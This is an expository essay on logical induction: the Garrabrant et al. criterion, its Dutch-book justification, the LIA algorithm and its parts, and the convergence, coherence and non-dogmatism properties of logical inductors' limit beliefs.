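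Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) discusses a similar case, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The person can comply fully with the standard theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The criterion removes this demand, since the reasoner may give odds on the digit until it learns the answer. It does not help the reasoner decide whether the computation is worth its cost, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as an open problem.

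If a program is to calculate the prices, the traders must be limited in some way, for much the same reason that Putnam's diagonal argument defeats every computable predictor. Suppose a trader has enough time, before writing its strategy, to calculate today's price for the earlier sentence that is true exactly when that price is below 50 cents. If the price will be below 50 cents, the trader orders one share, and otherwise it sells one. Each order is a fixed number with no price in its formula, so the continuity rule permits it. The trader gains at least 50 cents each time, and it can keep its risk to 50 cents by waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next. A trader like this would exploit any computable market whose deductive process settles such sentences. A logical inductor is safe from it only because the prices take longer to calculate than a polynomial-time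 trader has.

Traders need some limit on their running time, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. Polynomial time is convenient because running one polynomial-time program on the output of another still takes polynomial time, which makes it easy to build new traders out of old ones. Limiting traders to n<sup>2</sup> steps on day n would give a weaker criterion that a faster algorithm could meet. The polynomial limit also allows traders that are far too slow to run in practice, such as one that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps on day n and so needs 10<sup>100</sup> steps on day 10.

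### Whether exploitable beliefs are irrational

*A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018) describes arguing from "exploitable" to "irrational" as a common strategy in philosophy, which people also use against cyclical preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money.

In logical induction, the main argument for this step is that an opportunity to profit forever is a sign that the prices don't reflect some pattern. Suppose a market uses Yuan's rule for untested numbers to price the claim that each even number is prime. The rule sets the price at 1 divided by the number's natural logarithm, so "100 is prime" costs about 22 cents, although no even number above 2 is prime. A trader can sell a share in "4 is prime" on day 2, "6 is prime" on day 3, and so on. The prices fall towards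 zero, but their sum grows without limit. If the deductive process refutes each sentence by the day of the sale, the trader exploits the market. To avoid this, the market has to stop overpricing these claims, which means correcting a fault in its concept of a prime.

Garrabrant and colleagues also argue for the criterion from its consequences. They designed the theory to satisfy two of their 17 desiderata, and ten others turned out to follow, including good calibration and coherence in the limit. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. It is good evidence, because people had wanted those ten features for reasons unrelated to bets. But it doesn't explain why losing money should be a fault in a belief.

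Critics of Dutch book arguments have long said that being open to a guaranteed loss isn't a flaw in the beliefs themselves. *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (Christensen 1996) sets out the objection. No clever bookies know our credences and can force us to bet, so the threat isn't real. Even if it were, a belief that loses its owner money may be impractical without being a bad belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who points out that whenever incoherent prices allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss, the same bets in the opposite direction guarantee a gain, which he calls a "Czech book". If the possible loss makes incoherence irrational, it is not obvious why the possible gain doesn't make it rational.

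The same symmetry holds in logical induction. Every trader has a mirror image that sells whatever the original buys and loses exactly what the original gains. A reasoner that traded with both would break even, however bad its prices were. So the criterion makes little sense as advice about protecting money. Its defenders have to say that the profits show a fault in the prices, whether or not anyone collects them.

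Ramsey answered that incoherence is an inconsistency in a person's preferences, because the person values the same bets differently depending on their description. Christensen thinks this misplaces the fault, because something would be wrong with a being that thought P more likely than "P or Q" even if it had no preferences.

Christensen's own reply is that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, that is, justifies them, whether or not the person who holds it is willing to bet. A credence of 2/3, for example, sanctions odds of 2 to 1. If someone can work out, without investigating the world, how to use the odds that a set of beliefs sanctions to inflict a sure loss, then the odds are defective, and therefore so are the beliefs. Christensen does not claim that this argument is conclusive.

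One difficulty is that bets can be fair separately but not together. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to risk all $4 on both. Wolfgang Schwarz avoids this problem in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* by imagining a second person with the same credences whose only aim is to make as much money as possible from the bets on offer. That person accepts a certain, avoidable loss. Since there is nothing wrong with the person's aim, Schwarz concludes that the fault must be in the credences, which the first person shares. This is a good reply, though it assumes that credences can be judged separately from preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a similar argument that Christensen made later fails at this point because it shows a fault only in the combination of the two.

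Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* compares incoherence to logical inconsistency more directly. On her account, a person is incoherent if they would accept a set of bets as fair even though it loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. This fits the sale of A and B above quite well, because the trader's profit depends only on the published sentence "not both A and B", whatever A and B are about.

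These replies work best for arbitrage of that kind, where anyone who looked at the prices and the published sentences could see the fault. They don't cover a trader that wins because its programmer happened to know a digit of pi. A reasoner that loses to that trader once is ignorant but not irrational. Losing to it forever is harder to excuse, since the digit will by then have been on the published list for a long time. Losing forever to the trader that sells shares in even numbers is also hard to excuse, because its method is short and takes little enough computation that the reasoner could have used it too. A reasoner fails the criterion only if its losses continue without limit, so the criterion is fairer to a limited reasoner than the classic test.

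The drawback of this fairness is that the criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. A market could price "1+1=2" at 5 cents for its first trillion days, correct the price the next day, and still be a logical inductor. Meeting the criterion is therefore a reason to approve of how a reasoner's credences develop over an endless future, but it does not guarantee that the reasoner's credences today are reasonable.

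## The algorithm, and what it guarantees at a finite time

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable prices can meet the logical induction criterion. Their algorithm, LIA, produces such prices for any deductive process. It has three parts. MarketMaker finds prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing, Budgeter caps what a trader can lose, and TradingFirm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one large trader. Each day LIA passes TradingFirm's orders to MarketMaker and uses the resulting prices as that day's credences.

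### MarketMaker

MarketMaker takes one trader's strategy for the day and all earlier prices as input. Because the strategy is a formula, MarketMaker can compute what the trader would order at any prices before setting that day's prices.

Suppose the trader deals in only one sentence, A, and orders 3 × (0.70 − p) shares when the price is p. It buys below 70 cents and sells above 70 cents. At exactly 70 cents it doesn't trade, so it gains nothing whether or not A is true, which makes 70 cents a suitable price.

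With many sentences, suitable prices are harder to find, because the order for one sentence may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they always exist by using an adjustment rule:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered,

where any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. Adding shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the prices that this rule leaves unchanged are exactly the ones MarketMaker needs. If the rule leaves a price between 0 and 1 unchanged, the trader is ordering nothing. If it leaves a price of $1 unchanged, the trader may be buying, but it is paying $1 for a share worth at most $1. At a price of 0 the trader may be selling, but it receives nothing for the shares. So the trader cannot gain in any world.

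Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. The theorem says that any continuous function from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point unchanged. The prices of m sentences are a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule is continuous because the trader's orders are, which is why the algorithm needs the ban on orders that jump.

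The theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to it. In the example, the trader buys 0.6 shares at 50 cents, so the rule raises the price to $1. At $1 the trader sells 0.9 shares, so the price falls to 10 cents. At 10 cents it buys 1.8 shares, and the price returns to $1. The price then alternates between $1 and 10 cents forever.

MarketMaker therefore tries fractions one after another and accepts an approximation. On day n, it stops at the first prices that limit the trader's gain to 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars in every world. On day 3 the limit is 12.5 cents, and the search might go as follows.

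| Price tried | Trader's order | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 2.1 shares | $2.10 | $0 |
| 1 | sells 0.9 shares | $0 | $0.90 |
| 1/2 | buys 0.6 shares | $0.30 | −$0.30 |
| 1/3 | buys 1.1 shares | $0.73 | −$0.37 |
| 2/3 | buys 0.1 shares | $0.03 | −$0.07 |

The price on day 3 is therefore 2/3. On day 5 the limit is about 3.1 cents, which rules out 2/3. The search then continues through quarters, fifths, sixths and sevenths, and stops at 5/7.

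The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than $1. A trader that trades at MarketMaker's prices every day therefore cannot gain more than $1 in total, so it doesn't exploit the market. MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process to set these prices.

### Budgeter

A logical inductor has to withstand every polynomial-time trader, but MarketMaker handles only one. Adding all the traders' orders together would not be enough, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. The combined trader might then break even while one of its members exploited the market.

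Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Each day it calculates how much of the budget the trader would have left in each world consistent with the sentences published so far. If the day's trade could lose more than that in any of those worlds, Budgeter scales the whole trade down. If the trader's original, unscaled trades would have used up the budget by the end of some earlier day, in a world consistent with the sentences published by then, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later trades.

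For example, suppose a trader with a $2 budget tries to buy three shares in A every day at 50 cents each. On day 1 it spends $1.50. On day 2 it has only 50 cents left in the worlds where A is false, so Budgeter cuts the order to one share. From day 3 on, the trader can't trade. But if the deductive process publishes A on day 2, no world in which A is false remains, so buying A carries no risk and Budgeter lets the trader buy three shares a day indefinitely.

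Published sentences affect the prices only in this way. Once the process has published A, traders that buy A can continue indefinitely, while traders that sell A use up their budgets and drop out, so the price rises.

Budgeter never changes the trades of a trader whose losses always stay below the budget b. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so its trades are unchanged when b is large enough.

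### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of all the polynomial-time traders, but no program can decide in general which programs run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for at most as many steps as the polynomial's value at n. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the pair places no orders that day. Every pair on the list therefore behaves as a polynomial-time trader, and every polynomial-time trader appears at least once.

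Nobody knows in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so TradingFirm gives one copy of each trader a budget of $1, another copy $2, and so on. It multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2<sup>k+b</sup>. Trader k starts on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. There are infinitely many copies, but the calculation is finite because all of a trader's copies above a certain budget place the same orders.

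The weights limit how much TradingFirm can lose. The copy of trader k with budget b can cost it at most b/2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all the copies. So if any trader on the list exploits the market, TradingFirm does too. Suppose trader 10 exploits the market on a budget of $3. Its copy has a weight of 1/8192, so once the copy has gained $8,192,000, it has earned TradingFirm $1,000. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so TradingFirm's gains grow without limit as the copy's do.

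### The loop, and why no trader on the list can exploit it

LIA repeats three steps, starting with an empty table of prices.

1. On day n, TradingFirm uses the prices of the earlier days to produce one combined strategy.
2. MarketMaker finds prices at which that strategy can gain at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars in any world.
3. LIA adds those prices to the table and moves on to day n + 1.

No polynomial-time trader exploits these prices, so LIA is a logical inductor. If one did, TradingFirm would exploit them as well, and its gains would grow without limit. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1.

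The same reasoning limits a trader's gains on every day. TradingFirm gains less than $1 in total and loses at most $2 on all the other copies, so any one copy contributes less than $3. Before weighting, trader k's copy with budget b therefore gains less than 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars. On a $1 budget, this limit is $12 for the first trader on the list and about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> dollars for trader 100.

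### How the order of the traders matters

The proof works for any list of the traders, but the prices depend on who comes first. Suppose the first two traders deal only in A. At price p, one orders 3 × (0.70 − p) shares and the other orders 3 × (0.30 − p). While their budgets last, the copies of the first trader on the list have a combined weight of 1/2, and those of the second have 1/4. Their combined order is zero at the weighted average of 70 and 30 cents, which is about 57 cents if the 70-cent trader comes first and about 43 cents if the 30-cent trader does.

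If the deductive process later publishes A, both orders lead to the same price in the long run, because the sellers run out of money. If the axioms never settle A, the order can affect the price forever.

The order of the traders can also have a lasting effect on an agent's choices. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and uses a logical inductor to estimate what each choice would lead to. Traders near the top of the list might bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly. If their bets are large enough, the agent takes the $5, and since it never takes the $10, those bets never lose. With a different list, the agent would take the $10. One can call this a defect in the agent's reasoning or treat the order as a preference built into the agent, but either list gives an inductor that satisfies the criterion. The choice of programming language in Solomonoff's mixture is similarly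 free.

### Running time and rates of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for LIA, though they call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal". LIA's running time depends on how the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and they chose their definitions to make the proofs clear, with little regard for speed.

LIA is slow because it has to search through so many possibilities. If the traders deal in 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only multiples of 10 cents, there are 11<sup>20</sup> combinations of prices, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Budgeter has to find each trader's worst result among all the ways of making the sentences true or false. There are about a million ways for 20 sentences, and more ways for 300 sentences than atoms in the observable universe. LIA must also run the traders themselves, some of which are very slow.

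A logical inductor that does more computing each day might need fewer days to reach good prices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the details of this trade-off open, but they prove that for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, no program can compute how long to wait for the price of a provable sentence to settle near $1. Given a sentence and a tolerance, such a program would output a day after which the sentence's price, if the sentence is provable, stays above $1 minus the tolerance. We could then find out whether any sentence S is provable by running two searches at once.

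1. Look for a proof of S.
2. For each tolerance 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day after the one the program names on which the price of S is at or below $1 minus the tolerance.

If S is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If S is not provable, its price in a logical inductor settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches always finishes, so together they would decide whether any sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible for theories of this kind.

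This result concerns all sentences at once, but more can be guaranteed for a single sentence that the deductive process has already published. From then on, a trader can buy one share whenever the price is 90 cents or less, and buy less as the price rises above that. Each full purchase earns at least 10 cents without risk. If this is trader k, the bound on its $1 copy implies that, once it has started, LIA's price can be 90 cents or less on fewer than 60 × 2<sup>k</sup> days. The bound doesn't give a date after which there will be no more such days, because a trader that has done nothing for a million years still has its whole budget and can spend it on selling the sentence.

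### Changing the beliefs of finitely many days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether the market meets the criterion, so the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day.

To see why, suppose a trader exploits the original prices, and a second market differs from them on only finitely many days. A programmer can write the original prices for those days into a copy of the trader, so that it uses them instead of the altered ones and places the same orders as the original. The copy's results differ only by what it gains or loses on the altered days, which is a fixed sum. Its gains are therefore still unlimited, so it exploits the altered market. The same argument shows that if a trader exploits the altered market, a modified copy exploits the original one.

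No finite record of credences, however wise or foolish, therefore counts for or against a reasoner under the criterion. A table of a person's credences on each day of an 80-year life has about 29,000 columns. If LIA's prices fill all the later columns, the whole table meets the criterion. If every later price is 50 cents, some trader exploits the table by buying a published theorem every day. Dividing the life into seconds instead of days changes nothing, because the number of columns is still finite.

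Applying the criterion to the reasoner's method, which determines what the reasoner would believe on every future day, does not ensure useful beliefs within a human lifetime. A method that gives every sentence a credence of 0 for 29,000 days, or about 79 years, and then runs LIA still meets the criterion.

Another reply is that many respectable results concern only the long run. From the law of large numbers alone, for example, we can't tell how often a fair coin will land heads in its first thousand tosses. But statisticians also have results about finite numbers of tosses, whereas the logical induction criterion alone gives no comparable guarantee at a finite time. For instance, in 10,000 tosses, the chance that the share of heads falls outside 48% to 52% is less than 1 in 10,000.

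The bound of 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars gives LIA a guarantee at finite times, but it can be too loose to be useful. The trader described earlier gains at least 30 cents a day from two incompatible sentences priced at $1.30 in total. If it is trader 100 and has a $1 budget, the bound allows this mispricing to recur on about 2.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> days, while the universe is only about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> days old.

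Part of the problem is the choice of weights, which halve with every place on the list. The proof would also work if 1/2<sup>k</sup> were replaced by 1/(k(k+1)), because these numbers also add up to 1. Trader 100 could then gain less than $60,600 on a $1 budget, so the mistake could recur on at most about 202,000 days, or 550 years, which is much better but still too slow for a person.

A useful trader is also likely to come later than number 100 on the list. If the list goes in order of program length, a program 100 bits long may come after about 10<sup>30</sup> shorter ones, and it cannot trade before its turn. LIA prices a sentence at 0 until an active trader deals in it, so it may price both a statement and its negation at 0. A user also cannot speed LIA up by directing it at one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant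 and colleagues suggest that a separate program could direct the computing and consult a partly trained logical inductor, but they call this speculative.

A reasoner with a short life therefore needs a list on which the useful traders come early. That list has to come from someone else or from an earlier process such as evolution. If a reasoner has a good concept of a prime number after 29,000 days, the list is much of the reason. The criterion guarantees only that a bad list will eventually stop mattering for the sentences that the deductive process settles.

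### Whether anything can approximate a logical inductor

An impractical ideal can still be useful if we can approximate it. Engineers calculate with real numbers although a computer stores only finitely many digits, because they can work out how large the rounding error may be. Logical induction is hard to approximate this way, because even a trader with a tiny weight can matter in the long run. Trader 1,000's copy with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/2<sup>1001</sup>, but if the copy's gains grow without limit, so does that fraction of them. Leaving the trader out for good could therefore make the market fail the criterion, so LIA has to keep running every trader forever, in copies with every budget.

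The difficulty comes from the criterion, so any other algorithm that met it would have the same difficulty. A logical inductor must guard against every polynomial-time trader, including those that follow no pattern a person would recognise and simply compute facts one at a time, such as the digits of pi. A finite computation cannot easily imitate a strategy of trying every trader.

On its first n days, LIA runs only the first n traders, so every finite run leaves out almost all of them. A reasoner with a finite life who drops the traders LIA would not run in that time loses only protection that would have come too late. The criterion does not reflect this, because a market that resists most traders but not all of them still fails.

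A more modest standard would use a finite list of traders. Suppose there are 1,000, each with a $1 budget and a weight of 1/1000, and all of them start on day 1. The reasoning behind LIA then shows that none of them can ever gain more than $2,000. This guarantee holds from the first day, but it covers only the mistakes that those traders can detect, and the general theorems about logical inductors no longer apply. One could also admit only traders with short programs, which would exclude those that rely on long lists of memorised facts.

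For practical use, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then finding roughly stable prices by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They leave open the empirical question of whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and that the right comparison is with Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody can run that predictor, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They hope that LIA's market will be useful in the same way.

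A general argument also supports studying ideals separately from approximations. Someone who has heard a forecaster correctly predict the next day's weather for ten years will trust tomorrow's forecast without first listing every way the forecaster might be doing it and giving each a prior probability. Probability theory doesn't describe how she reaches her conclusion, but it is still a good account of ideal reasoning from the evidence.

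This defence is weaker for logical induction than for probability theory. A reasoner with unlimited time doesn't need credences about provable sentences, because it can prove them. Logical uncertainty matters because time is limited, so a theory of it can't treat that limit as a detail to add later. Logical induction partly accounts for the limit, since a program can calculate each day's credences and the reasoner must form them before it has seen all the proofs. But it models a reasoner that, unlike any person or computer, always has another day.

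## What the beliefs converge to

A logical inductor's prices can be unreasonable on any particular day, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each sentence A converges to a single value, P<sub>∞</sub>(A). These values are the inductor's limit beliefs, and the theorems about them hold for every logical inductor, however it calculates its prices.

### Why the prices settle

If the price of A never settled, there would be two values that it kept crossing. Suppose it keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share below 40 cents, sell it above 60 cents, and gain at least 20 cents each time. The trader doesn't have to predict when the price will turn, because its program contains the two thresholds and it acts only after the price has crossed one. Nobody has to know the right thresholds either, because there is a trader for every pair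 of fractions. None of these traders can exploit a logical inductor, so the price must settle.

This sketch leaves out a limit on how much the trader buys. Suppose the trader buys one share at 40 cents on every day of a low period, then sells all its shares at 60 cents when the price rises. Suppose also that each low period lasts ten times as long as the one before, and that the deductive process never proves or disproves A.

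| Length of low period | Cost of shares | Net worth before selling, if A is false | Net worth after selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $4 | −$4 | $2 |
| 100 days | $40 | −$38 | $22 |
| 1,000 days | $400 | −$378 | $222 |
| 10,000 days | $4,000 | −$3,778 | $2,222 |

The trader profits on every batch, but its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market. The proof therefore uses a trader that tracks its holdings and never holds more than one share.

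The trader's orders must also change continuously with the price. It can buy a full share at 40 cents or less, part of a share between 40 and 45 cents, and nothing above that. It sells in the same way, starting at 55 cents and selling everything at 60. Each full swing of the price therefore earns it at least 10 cents, and it never risks more than 45 cents. If the swings went on forever, its gains would have no limit. Since no such trader can exploit a logical inductor, the swings must stop.

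If this is trader k on LIA's list, the earlier bound on its gains implies that there are fewer than 60 × 2<sup>k</sup> full swings after the trader starts, but does not determine when the last one occurs.

### Coherence in the limit

Prices can settle without being sensible. In a table with 0.5 in every cell, for example, they have settled from the start. Gaifman showed in 1964 that a set of credences is coherent if it meets three conditions:

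- If the axioms prove A, the credence in A is 1.
- If the axioms refute A, the credence in A is 0.
- If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

A logical inductor's limit beliefs meet all three conditions. Suppose A and B are incompatible and their prices settle at 30 and 20 cents, but the price of "A or B" settles at 60 cents. A trader can wait until the prices are close to these values and the published sentences rule out "A and B". From then on, it sells a share in "A or B" every day and buys one share each in A and B. The payouts cancel out in every remaining world, and the trader keeps about 10 cents a day. Similar traders buy shares in theorems priced below $1 and sell shares in refuted sentences priced above $0.

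If the axioms prove that A implies B, a logical inductor's limit credence in A is no greater than its limit credence in B, even if the axioms neither prove nor refute either sentence. For example, let X be "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and let Y be "Peano arithmetic with X added as an axiom is consistent". Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it neither proves nor refutes X or Y. But it does prove that Y implies X, so every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has a limit credence in X at least as high as its limit credence in Y.

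A much simpler program also converges correctly on everything the axioms settle. It prices each sentence at $0 until a proof appears and at $1 afterwards. But if the axioms settle neither X nor "not X", it prices both at $0 forever, although one of them must be true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) argues similarly that prices in a market that pays only when someone proves a sentence would estimate whether the sentence is provable, not whether it is true. A logical inductor's prices for X and "not X" add up to $1 in the limit, because the criterion values shares by what they would pay in possible worlds, and exactly one of the two sentences is true in each world.

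### Sentences and theories that the axioms leave open

Coherence alone would allow a limit credence of 1 in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Non-dogmatism rules this out by requiring a limit credence above 0 for every sentence the axioms do not refute and below 1 for every sentence they do not prove.

In an earlier example, the price halved every day, and a trader exploited it by buying one share a day. The general proof has to cover prices that fall more slowly. Its trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. However long it waits between purchases, it spends less than $1 in total. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect unlimited shares, and since the axioms never refute the sentence, each share would always be worth $1 in some remaining world.

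The theorem concerns only the limit, so a logical inductor can price an unproved sentence at $0 or $1 on some days and correct the price later. By contrast, a Bayesian who gives a statement probability 0 can never raise it by conditioning.

Non-dogmatism about single sentences doesn't guarantee a reasonable credence in a whole theory. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZFC, the standard foundation for mathematics, has infinitely many axioms. Suppose an inductor that starts from pure logic gives each axiom a limit credence of 50%, independently of the rest. Its credence that the first ten are all true is then about 1 in 1,000, and this credence approaches 0 as more axioms are included.

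Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, the limit credence in "the first n axioms are all true" stays above some fixed positive number as n grows. They call this uniform non-dogmatism, and their proof uses a series of traders.

1. Trader k buys these combined sentences when they cost less than 1/(k+1) dollars, up to k+1 shares in total. It therefore spends at most $1.
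2. If the credences had no positive lower limit, every trader in the series would eventually buy all its shares. In a world where the whole theory is true, trader k would then gain at least k dollars.
3. Each of these gains is finite, so the proof combines half of trader 2's orders, a quarter of trader 8's, an eighth of trader 24's, a sixteenth of trader 64's, and so on. The combined trader risks at most $1, but in that world its gains are at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + ... dollars, which has no limit.

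The theorem does not apply to the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, because no program can list them. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives a limit credence of 0 to all of them holding together. To see why, suppose that as we add more truths to a conjunction, the limit credence in it falls towards some r above 0.

1. Some finite combination of truths, C, then has a limit credence below 1.5r.
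2. For any true A, "C and A" has a limit credence of at least r. Given C, every truth therefore has a credence above 2/3, and every falsehood has a credence below 1/3.
3. A program could then approximate arithmetical truth in the limit, by checking whether its current estimate of the credence in a sentence, given C, was above one half. Tarski's theorem rules this out.

So a logical inductor leaves room for each truth of arithmetic, but its limit beliefs give no chance at all to the complete list.

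### A minimum credence for short sentences

The Occam bound makes non-dogmatism quantitative. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence A, in a fixed programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. There is a positive constant C such that, for every sentence A,

P<sub>∞</sub>(A) ≥ C × 2<sup>−κ(A)</sup> if the axioms do not refute A, and

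P<sub>∞</sub>(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2<sup>−κ(A)</sup> if they do not prove A.

The minimum for a sentence that takes 30 bits to describe is therefore 1/1024 of the minimum for one that takes 20. The proof uses traders like those above, except that each has an allowance of 2<sup>−κ(A)</sup> dollars for each sentence A. In such a language the allowances add up to at most $1. No program can compute κ(A) exactly, so the traders use an estimate that improves as they find shorter programs.

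This bound does not imply that simpler sentences are more likely to be true, since a sentence and its negation take almost the same number of bits to describe. It is also not much help in practice, because C depends on the inductor and the programming language, and the theorem establishes only that some positive C exists.

### Matching Solomonoff's predictor, and going further

Limit beliefs can also predict observations. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, … to the language that do not appear in the axioms. Each symbol stands for one bit of data, so the string 01 becomes the sentence "not b<sub>1</sub>, and b<sub>2</sub>". Let P<sub>∞</sub>(x) be the limit credence in the sentence for the string x, and let M(x) be the universal semimeasure's probability for x. The limit beliefs dominate the universal semimeasure, meaning that there is a positive constant C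 such that P<sub>∞</sub>(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every x.

Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on log loss. On any sequence, the total log loss of the limit beliefs is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/C) more than that of Solomonoff's mixture. If C were 1/1024, the extra loss would be at most 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence.

The domination is strict, meaning that for any constant, some string x has a limit credence greater than that constant times M(x). The proof considers sequences that sort programs, in which the nth bit is 0 if the nth program halts and outputs 0, 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and either value otherwise. No program can compute a sorting sequence, because another program could then look up its own bit and output the opposite. But a program can list the requirements one at a time by running all the programs and noting their outputs. By uniform non-dogmatism, the limit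 beliefs therefore give the sorting sequences a positive total probability.

The universal semimeasure M gives the sorting sequences a total probability of 0. Suppose it gave them 10%. Then for some length, the strings of that length that begin a sorting sequence would have a total probability of at most 12%. To find a later bit, a program could approximate M from below until it had found 8% on longer strings that start with one of these, then choose whichever value of the bit had the larger share of that 8%. If that value were wrong, at least 4% would belong to strings that break the rules, leaving at most 8% for the sorting sequences, which contradicts the 10%. The program would therefore always choose correctly and compute a sorting sequence, which is impossible.

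This argument does not apply to the limit beliefs, because a program cannot approximate them from below. An inductor's price can fall as well as rise, so a price of 8% today may be lower tomorrow. The advantage over Solomonoff's mixture holds only in the limit, not for the prices on any given day.

Logical inductors have an advantage over the universal semimeasure in reasoning about mathematics. If the semimeasure is conditioned on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day, its probability for the accumulated axioms goes to 0, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the conditional probabilities may then be poorly behaved. Logical inductors avoid this problem because their credences conditional on a new axiom form a logical inductor over the enlarged theory, provided that the conditional credence in A given B is set to 1 whenever the price of "A and B" exceeds the price of B. Without that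 rule, prices of 12 cents for "A and B" and 1 cent for B would imply that A is 1,200% likely given B.

A single inductor over strings of bits can serve for many theories. The post *what are universal inductors again* describes matching bits with the sentences of a theory, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, and conditioning on the bits for its proved theorems. The resulting credences form a logical inductor over that theory.

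### Whether the limit is the correct probability

Every logical inductor's probability for a sentence converges to 1 if the axioms prove the sentence and to 0 if they refute it. If they do neither, the logical induction criterion does not fix the limit. The order of LIA's traders can affect it, and a short construction shows how far two logical inductors can disagree.

Suppose the axioms leave X open and one inductor's price for it settles at 50 cents. We can make a second table of prices in which the possibility that X is true counts three times as heavily. Writing P for the old prices, the new price of any sentence A is

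q = [3P(A and X) + P(A and not X)] / [3P(X) + P(not X)].

The new price of X settles at 3/4. Now suppose a trader exploited the new table. Whenever it bought a share in A at the new price q, a second trader could place four orders at the old prices:

- buy three shares in "A and X"
- sell 3q shares in X
- buy one share in "A and not X"
- sell q shares in "not X".

By the definition of q, these orders cost nothing overall. They gain three times as much as the original purchase if X is true, and the same amount as the original purchase if X is false. The second trader would therefore exploit the old table, which is impossible. So the new table, with small repairs on days when the old prices are badly incoherent, is also a logical inductor over the same axioms. A multiplier of 99 instead of 3 would give X a limit credence of 99%, and a multiplier of 1/99 would give it 1%.

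Logical inductors can also disagree about sentences that the axioms do settle, though only temporarily about each sentence. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that averaging two logical inductors over the same deductive process does not always give a third, which answers a question from Sam Eisenstat. For each day n, take the sentence "the first inductor's price for this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. Even slower traders that have time to calculate those prices cannot exploit the second inductor, so on day n it already prices the sentence near $1 if it is true and near $0 if it is false. The average is then near 75 cents for a true sentence and near 25 cents for a false one. A fast trader can tell from the average price whether the sentence is true, and gain about 25 cents each day.

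Some non-dogmatic coherent distributions are not the limit of any logical inductor. A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many logical inductors, because each one needs a program. But two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, so most of those averages are not the limit of any logical inductor.

Calling the limit beliefs perfect is risky, because a trader could exploit a market that used them as its prices every day. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues this with a branching tree of sentences about an unknown string of bits. In outline, the two continuations of any string share its price, so one of them costs at most half as much. A trader who follows the cheaper branch can buy one share at each level for at most 50 cents, then 25 cents, then 12.5 cents and so on, spending no more than $1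 in total. If the string follows that path forever, the trader gains without limit, though the limit beliefs give that path a probability of 0. The exploit seems to result more from counting gains in any world not yet ruled out, however unlikely, than from a fault in the beliefs.

### Whether the disagreement is a defect

Some sentences have no single correct probability. Euclid's first four postulates neither prove nor disprove the fifth, because they hold both in flat geometry, where the fifth is true, and in hyperbolic geometry, where it is false. The probability that the fifth is true therefore depends on which geometry is meant, or on how likely each one is to be meant.

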